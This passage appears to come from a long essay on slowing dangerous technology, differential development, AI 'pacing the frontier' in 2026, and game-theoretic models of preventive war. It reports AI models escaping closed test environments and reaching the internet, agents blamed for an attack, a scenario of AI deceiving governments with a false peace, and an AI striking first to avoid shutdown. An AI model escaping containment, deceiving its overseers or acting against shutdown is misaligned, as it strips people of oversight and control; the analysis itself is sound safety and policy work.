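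In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create "mirror" bacteria, urged that nobody make them. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The proposal would leave almost all of biology unrestricted, as Kurzweil wanted relinquishment to do.

Max More's reply to Joy, published by the Extropy Institute, called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He put the chance of a successful global ban at practically zero, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to hateful ones. He argued that even Kurzweil's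 narrow limits would restrain only those who chose to obey them, so he wanted open societies to speed up their own research, particularly on defences.

His moral objection was that delay also causes deaths. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction", in which humanity dies out one person at a time.

The strength of this objection depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a new technology would prevent half of those deaths, and a ban delays it by one year. Then roughly 30 million more people die, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. By a simple count of lives, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Joy, who cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of extinction, could easily believe that it would. Someone who thinks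 the risk is tiny, or that a ban would only postpone it, would side with More. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger.

More would not have accepted the result of such a calculation anyway. He wrote that mere survival was not enough for him, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances.

### How well have bans worked?

Joy's best evidence was that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else to do so. According to Joy, the government reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so American research would mostly arm America's enemies. An international treaty on biological weapons followed in 1972, and one on chemical weapons in 1993.

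The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors who might have discovered it. This is what More feared, but the United States had given up little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

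The 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer has worked better, cutting their production by about 99%. Manufacturers had substitutes, and cheating could be detected. When factories in eastern China began making one of the banned chemicals again in the 2010s, scientists found it in the air, and the emissions later fell. More's example, nuclear weapons, is less one-sided than he thought. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

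These bans have worked best where countries lost little by complying and could see who was cheating. Joy knew that the three technologies he feared were harder cases. Companies were pursuing them for profit, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of ethics that would oblige scientists to report dangerous work even if they suffered greatly for it. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. His critics dismissed this as a fantasy too quickly, but he gave no reason why competing companies and governments would agree to it.

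How well a ban has to work depends on how much harm one breach can do. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom observed that imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves in nature could be fatal. The number of people who could break the ban also matters, just as the danger from small groups grows with the number of people able to attack.

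The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was still too dismissive of partial bans, which can be worth having just as door locks are, even though locks don't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen notes that opponents of nuclear power seem to have delayed some kinds of reactor without banning them, by making them expensive to develop. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

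### Changing the order

Bostrom argued that even if bans can't prevent a profitable technology, people may still be able to influence when it arrives and which technologies arrive before it. He named this approach differential technological development. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

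A simple example shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a dangerous invention will arrive in ten years and an effective defence in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 5%. If everything happened twice as fast, the gap would shrink to two and a half years and the risk to about 2.5%, while at half speed the gap would grow to ten years and the risk to almost 10%. Delaying the invention by three years and bringing the defence forward by two would remove the gap. General acceleration helps in this example only because the defence speeds up as much as the danger does, which is doubtful for defences that need clinical trials and factories.

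Bostrom's *FAQ* recommended this approach as more promising than Joy's. It added that if nobody can verify a ban on a technology with decisive military uses, responsible countries should try to develop it faster than potential enemies. That advice is less cautious than it sounds, because every country tends to consider itself responsible, so several could follow it at once and end up in an arms race.

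In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the idea as a principle for people who fund and regulate research. They divided helpful technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that protect people from it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal. A funder can support any of these without banning anything.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. Bostrom's 2002 paper, by contrast, listed surveillance among the technologies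 worth pursuing vigorously. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless someone finds a safe design for it.

Accelerating defence does not help if the dangerous technology arrives first, and Buterin addressed this problem in a January 2025 update. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he favoured having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover all chips or none, so that nobody could use it against a single rival. This would give d/acc a way to slow AI development, though few people would call it decentralised.

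### Can anyone tell protection from danger?

Differential development works only if people can tell which technologies to speed up. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about this, often while insisting that the answer is obvious. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies and governments control the people who use them. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has immunised his own side.

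Opinions about which technologies to promote also change. In 2002 Bostrom thought that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could advise governments and help build defences against nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people now would call promoting superintelligence differential development, because public worry has moved from nanotechnology to AI. He objects that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, yet he finds it plausible that protecting the world will require AI of this kind.

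According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued against Joy in 2000 that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. This argument undermines confident optimism as much as confident pessimism. It is persuasive for technologies with many ordinary uses, but much less so for a virus designed to kill.

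The history of refrigeration combines several of these difficulties. Early refrigerators used ammonia and other poisonous gases. The chlorofluorocarbons that replaced them were not poisonous, so they would have passed a test for safer substitutes, and Nielsen counts the change as a case where the market reduced risk. Decades later, scientists found that the same chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Buyers had wanted to keep poison out of their kitchens, but they had little reason to protect the ozone layer, so protecting it took a treaty.

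Nielsen uses such cases to explain when companies provide safety without outside pressure. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, airlines and passengers had an immediate reason to demand safer aircraft, and manufacturers learned quickly. Companies have much weaker reasons to prevent harm that is slow, is hard to measure or falls on strangers. A pandemic that starts in a laboratory would mostly harm people who were never the laboratory's customers. Differential development needs public money, taxes or legal liability, because the market will supply too little protection against the disasters Bostrom had in mind.

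The idea is still useful for technologies such as better air filters and faster vaccine production, which are hard to turn into weapons. But the clear cases are mostly technologies that already exist, whereas Bostrom wanted to influence technologies that nobody has yet invented. Nielsen advises reassessing each line of work regularly and getting independent opinions from different kinds of people.

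### Who has to prove what?

When nobody can tell whether a technology is safe, whether it goes ahead can depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a possible harm is no excuse for doing nothing about it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures. The stricter Wingspread Declaration covers any threat to health or the environment and requires the people proposing an activity to show that it is safe.

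More reversed this in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He valued the freedom to innovate so highly that he put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He wanted them to count the benefits a restriction would prevent, treat natural and man-made risks alike, keep any limits in proportion to the danger, and set a date for reviewing them. His main complaint was that supporters of precaution imagine the worst result of acting and assume that nothing bad will follow from holding back. He wrote that if past generations had reasoned this way, we would have no chlorinated water or X-rays. Kevin Kelly made the same point in The Technium, adding that the harm from holding back can stay hidden for a long time.

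The complaint is fair against the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle but much weaker against the Rio version, which already requires the threat to be serious and the response to be cost-effective. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the practical choice as fixing problems along the way or solving them before acting. Fixing them along the way is usually better when people can survive their mistakes, as they could with most technologies in history.

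More's rules conflict when applied to a technology that could kill billions. He tells decision-makers to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, and an engineered pandemic is hypothetical until it happens. But he also gives priority to irreversible harm, and he doesn't explain what to do about a harm that is both hypothetical and irreversible.

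### Slowing AI in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI began to slow some of their work in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that no formal agreement required AI companies to do the same. By then people were already calling a deliberate slowdown "pacing the frontier".

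Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adopted the phrase in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. This is differential development applied to a single technology. He also expected progress to keep seeming fast.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after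 an 11-day pause.

Even this short pause revealed dangers, which is good evidence that slowing down can be useful. Outsiders know less about how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

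On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's safety and security. No incident had forced the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

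In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice. He considers a complete halt neither achievable nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead. But he wants legal limits on every leading company, since one that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two of his proposals that would directly affect the speed of development. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or use of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards, though he did not say what level of ability would justify this.

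On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Such limits require a way to measure AI's abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had already suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would miss many abilities a model gains after its initial training.

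Critics thought this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI could improve itself without human help. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.

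Others questioned whether the companies were slowing down at all. A group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) claimed in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. If so, a year that included a complete six-week stop would still bring over 75% more progress than the year before. OpenAI and Google also kept releasing new models that month. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected commercial motives for the slowdown. A delay can reduce risk whatever the motive, but one that suits a company's finances may end when those finances change.

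Competition pushes companies to keep going. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, which it does to set a good example. He thinks it could set the same example from second place.

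Only governments could hold every company to the same pace, and in late 2026 the American government was unwilling to do so. The White House had planned to vet the most advanced models before general release, but in September the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Lotz noted growing calls for restrictions and expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. At the start of December, however, the limits on speed were still voluntary, and Diario TI describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

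More was wrong on one point, because in 2026 leading companies did hold back a technology of enormous value, if only for weeks. That doesn't show that anyone can do so for years. AI is easier to hold back than the biology Joy feared, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and scarce chips, which few organisations have and which inspectors could find. But the knowledge spreads quickly once a model exists. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, so a company that paused alone for longer than that could lose its lead to developers who kept going, unless they had been relying on its work to keep up.

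## Would sudden shifts in power lead to war?

If a country is falling behind in a technology with decisive military uses, its leaders may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. A technology explosion could make such wars more likely by shifting the balance of power in months instead of decades.

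In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that two rational states should always have some bargain that both prefer to war, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. A rising state can make concessions now, but no court or police force can hold it to a promise to be generous once it is strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can lead to preventive war even between states that know each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

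In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States next, but controlling so much oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

### The model

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability $p$ this year and $p'$ from next year on. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever, but fighting destroys a share $d$ of it. The discount factor $\delta$ measures how much the states value next year's income compared with this year's. If $\delta$ is 0.9, an endless income of 1 a year is worth 10 today.

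By attacking now, the declining state can expect $p(1-d)/(1-\delta)$. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, 1, this year. In Fearon's version the rising state sets the terms, so from next year it leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting then. The declining state therefore attacks if

$$p(1-d) - \delta p'(1-d) > 1-\delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9, $d$ is 0.2, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in one year. The left side is 0.192 and the right side is 0.1, so the declining state attacks. It gets 4.8 from fighting and at most 3.88 from waiting. To keep the peace, the rising state would have to hand over 1.92 times the entire prize in the first year, which is impossible.

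Splitting the prize equally forever would be worth 5 to each side, more than either could expect from war. But from next year the rising state could demand 68% of the prize, and its rival would accept the other 32% because it couldn't expect more from fighting. Both sides can foresee this, so the rival has no reason to believe a promise to keep the split equal.

If the same fall takes four years, at 0.05 a year, the left side is 0.084 in the first year and gets smaller after that, so it never reaches 0.1. Power now shifts slowly enough for concessions to make up for the rival's loss. The rising state can keep the peace by giving its rival 84% of the prize in the first year, then 80%, 76% and 72%, and 32% once the balance has settled.

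How large a sudden shift must be to cause war depends on which state makes the offers. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version in which the declining state makes them and so keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. The right side of the condition becomes $1-\delta+\delta d$, or 0.28 with the same numbers. A one-year fall from 0.6 to 0.4 no longer causes war, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 does, because it gives 0.336. That larger fall would also be peaceful if it were spread over eight years. Starting from 0.6, a one-year drop of about 7 percentage points is enough for war in Fearon's version, compared with about 32 in Powell's.

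A tenfold speed-up would squeeze the four-year decline into less than five months. In this model, rapid economic growth makes matters worse, even though there would be more to share, because the future counts for more when the prize is growing. If the prize grows by 5% a year, even the four-year decline leads to war in Fearon's version. Growth would help only if people became so rich that they stopped caring about their share.

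The model leaves out allies, domestic politics and the possibility that a war settles nothing. Its main lesson is about speed, and its exact thresholds are not forecasts. The historical evidence is also more mixed than Taylor's claim suggests. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

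### Could nuclear weapons stop deterring?

In this model, nuclear weapons deter preventive war by making it too destructive. If war destroyed 60% of the prize instead of 20%, the sudden fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would give 0.096, just below the 0.1 needed for an attack. If it destroyed 90% or more, no loss of power, however large or sudden, would make attacking worthwhile. A preventive war against a nuclear power therefore makes sense only to leaders who think they can avoid retaliation.

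Some people expect AI to make that possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligent AI could easily disarm all its rivals. Automated research would turn a small lead in AI into an insurmountable one, and the leader would use it to invent new weapons and defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who holds this view, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

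*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also reports Fearon's reply, in a 2025 essay, that countermeasures could defeat such detection methods and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average six survive, and the chance that none do is about 0.2%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead. But this assumes that the warheads' chances of survival are independent. A cyber-attack on the system that sends launch orders could disable all the warheads at once, so command systems may be a greater weakness than the weapons.

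Countermeasures also take time. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If technology advanced ten times faster, a submarine that still took eleven years to build would face 110 years' worth of advances in detection by the time it was finished. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, but they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

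A country can also fear being attacked first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever country attacks first has a 70% chance of winning and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 56% of the prize to either country, and no peaceful division can give both that much. If the first attacker's chance were only 60%, attacking first would be worth 48%, and a roughly equal split could keep the peace.

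Powell treats an advantage to striking first as another sudden shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. Leaders in July 1914 apparently believed it was very large, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Weapons that make total defeat more likely can even discourage war, if states care most about survival.

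### Uncertainty and haste

States may also go to war because they disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct this mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have helped Russia prepare.

Rendall and colleagues think AI would make such disagreements more likely. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two sides could reach very different conclusions about the balance of power and each believe it was likely to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

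They also expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might let AI decide when to launch them. Several governments have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker country that is falling behind might want a similar system. Automation could make decisions more rational in some cases, but AI can miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might trick it.

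Uncertainty about a weapons programme can lead to war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its leaders believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. A secret AI project might be even harder to judge from outside, since a data centre looks much the same whether it is used to run a chatbot or design weapons.

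### Would anyone start a preventive war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that sudden shifts in power would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may not be able to destroy a rival's AI programme. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either of them risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from building an atomic bomb, although everyone could see how much the bomb would change the balance of power.

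These doubts are weaker if an intelligence explosion is visibly under way. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in the balance of power than the one Aschenbrenner describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one country develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

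Aschenbrenner's own proposal runs into this problem. He wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then offer China a deal in which the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In the model, a rising state can't make that promise believable. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack before the lead became decisive.

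It is also unclear whether both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not publicly talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that most of the talk of a race comes from Americans. The United States has loosened some restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed the winner would rule the world. But talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

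Taiwan is the most likely place for these pressures to combine with an existing dispute, because China claims the island and its factories supply most of the world's best chips. Whoever controlled the chips would be stronger in later disputes, so any concession over them could lead to further demands. Powell shows that bargaining over a source of power can cause war if a small concession brings a large jump in strength. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the states care almost as much about the future as the present, a concession would make war certain if it changed the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Control of Taiwan's chip factories might change it that much, though few other pieces of territory would.

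### What could make a sudden shift less dangerous?

Espionage might stop any country from getting far ahead. If a rival can steal each advance within a few months, the leader has little time to exploit it. But if technology moved ten times faster than usual, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the usual pace. Spies would have to work ten times faster to keep the gap as small as it is now.

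The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in a 2025 essay for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that developing advanced AI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AI could reduce misperception and miscalculation, two common causes of war. Better information would have helped Russia in 1904. But both sides already have perfect information in Fearon's model of preventive war, so a more accurate picture of the future could make a declining state more certain that it should attack now.

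AI might also help governments check that others are keeping an agreement, but this would avert a preventive war only if the agreement limited the shift in power itself. Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to restrain its own growth or share the sources of its strength, since this may save it from attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A modern equivalent might be a limit on computing power that inspectors could check, or shared access to the most advanced AI systems. Such a limit could turn one large shift into several small ones, which in the model prevents war. The limit would eventually stop working, because better algorithms would let people build the same systems with ordinary hardware.

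Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think AI could solve the commitment problem by helping countries make promises they can't break. For example, two rivals might jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty and give it control of certain weapons. This is the most complete answer to Fearon's argument, but both sides would have to trust the system more than they trust each other and build it before the balance of power shifted.

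### Larger arsenals

An industrial explosion would change the number of weapons as well as their quality. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list drone swarms among the new dangers and warn that rapid growth in industrial production could give states far larger arsenals. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Such growth would let states exceed that peak many times over.

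Larger arsenals could make a first strike less tempting. Destroying 99% of 600 warheads leaves six for retaliation, while destroying 99% of 60,000 leaves 600. But any war could be much worse, and more weapons create more opportunities for accidents. The same factories would also make interceptors, so neither side could be sure that its larger arsenal would still deter an attack.

The cost of an arms race can become a reason for war. In a second model, Powell supposes that states must pay every year to deter each other, and that the winner of a war can stop paying. If the states are patient, at least one of them prefers to attack whenever war would destroy less than the two sides together spend on deterrence. Suppose war would destroy 20% of their combined resources. If they spend 2.5% of them on arms, roughly the world average today, this motive is weak. If an arms race pushed arms spending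 to 25%, at least one state would do better by attacking.

In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence, and military spending never came close to consuming its economy. Very cheap robot labour might also keep arms affordable, unless each side spent all the savings on more arms.

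### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter a race without threatening nuclear war. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyber-attacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres themselves. A country that expected sabotage would have little reason to try.

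Sabotage is attractive because it could stop a shift in power with far less harm than war. It works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous and can disable it in time. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyber-attacks would be enough. Automated research could shorten the time available for sabotage from years to months, and the project's owner could copy its models to hidden or well-protected sites.

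Identifying the attacker is also difficult. Even OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A government might take longer to learn whether a failed training run was an accident, sabotage by a rival or the work of its own AI. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence fails if nobody can confidently identify the attacker. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

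Repeated sabotage creates a serious risk of war, even if each attack is unlikely to cause one. If each attack had a 1% chance of escalating into war, and there were five attacks a year, the chance of at least one war in ten years would be about 40%. Clear rules about which projects would provoke sabotage could reduce the number of attacks, but governments would have to agree on those rules while competing with each other.

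### Scenarios and war games

Other writers have imagined how such a race might go. The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote about a nanotechnology arms race in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described a world war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a race between an American and a Chinese AI company and has two endings. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, people act as leaders of governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues have described the patterns that facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

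| Scenario | What upsets the balance | Main assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Self-copying factories that can multiply weapons very quickly | Rival states, weak arms control and a large advantage to striking first | An unstable arms race that could end in war |
| *The Artilect War* | The prospect of godlike machines | Supporters and opponents of the machines can't compromise | A war late this century that kills billions |
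| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI that speeds up its own development, with China close behind | The American company continues despite signs that its AI is deceptive | AI systems arrange a false peace, then kill almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same race | The company slows down and builds AI it can control | No world war, but a small group of Americans gains enormous power |
| *Intelligence Rising* | The players' choices and unexpected crises | Players compete and bargain under rules set by the designers | Varied, with agreements that often prove fragile |

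The war de Garis predicts follows the logic of preventive war, although it is between political movements rather than states. In his account, the opponents of artilects must attack before anyone builds them, because afterwards it would be too late. He estimated billions of deaths partly by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of earlier major wars, but the historical record gives little support for assuming that death tolls must keep rising.

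Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes a full-scale war between the United States and China, even though power shifts very quickly. In both, AI systems help the two countries reach an agreement, so the story assumes that AI can make commitments that governments can't. In the race ending, the agreement is a trick that the AI systems play on both governments. An AI that could enforce a treaty would be very dangerous if its aims were hostile.

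Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and AI could also face a commitment problem. Humanity would be the declining state in Fearon's model, and people might want to shut down an AI system before it became too powerful to stop. A system that expected this might act first, even if both sides would do better by cooperating.

A scenario can reveal gaps in a plan and show how much depends on a single choice, as the two endings of *AI 2027* do, but it can't show how likely the events are. Every added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario requires ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance.

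Games have an advantage over written scenarios because the players can surprise the designers. But nobody in a game risks being killed, and the designers decide how fast AI improves and how well attacks work. The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* therefore can't be used to estimate how often real governments would cooperate. They would be a better test of Fearon's theory if some groups faced a sudden shift in power and others a gradual one, since any difference in how often players attacked would then be due to the speed of the shift.

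## Can institutions keep up with faster change?

Treaties, inspections and safety rules depend on people making decisions in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and 30 newly independent states form within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

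At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured bombing the missile sites. They needed several days to come round to a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Compressing the Cuban Missile Crisis into 31 hours makes it more dangerous only if Kennedy still thinks at normal speed. If people also thought, talked and travelled ten times faster, 31 hours would feel like 13 days and leave time for the same discussions. The danger comes from speeding up technology but not people, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to people being awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

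Suppose new technologies create eight problems a year that need a law, and a legislature can deal with ten, so it keeps up. If technology moves ten times faster, 80 problems arrive each year and the backlog grows by 70 a year. A legislature that also became ten times faster would keep up again, but one that became only five times faster would fall behind by 30 problems a year. General rules can reduce the number of new laws needed, since a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause covers many inventions at once. Fixed timetables make it harder to keep up. A four-year term of office would contain forty years of technological change at the old pace, so voters would be choosing leaders to handle problems that nobody had heard of on election day.

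The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already predicted in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) that major inventions would eventually come so fast that people wouldn't have time to understand how to use one before the next arrived. Once AI did most of the inventing, new technologies and ways of thinking might appear daily or hourly. Hanson's 1998 answer to Finney applies here too, because people can leave an invention unused until they understand it. That option helps a hospital choosing new equipment, but it helps a government much less if its enemies are already using the invention.

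### Soft and hard takeoff

In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished two speeds of transition. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which would be more like an avalanche or an earthquake than a social change. It might start by accident in an innocent experiment, or at the climax of an arms race, and it could well be beyond any rational planning.

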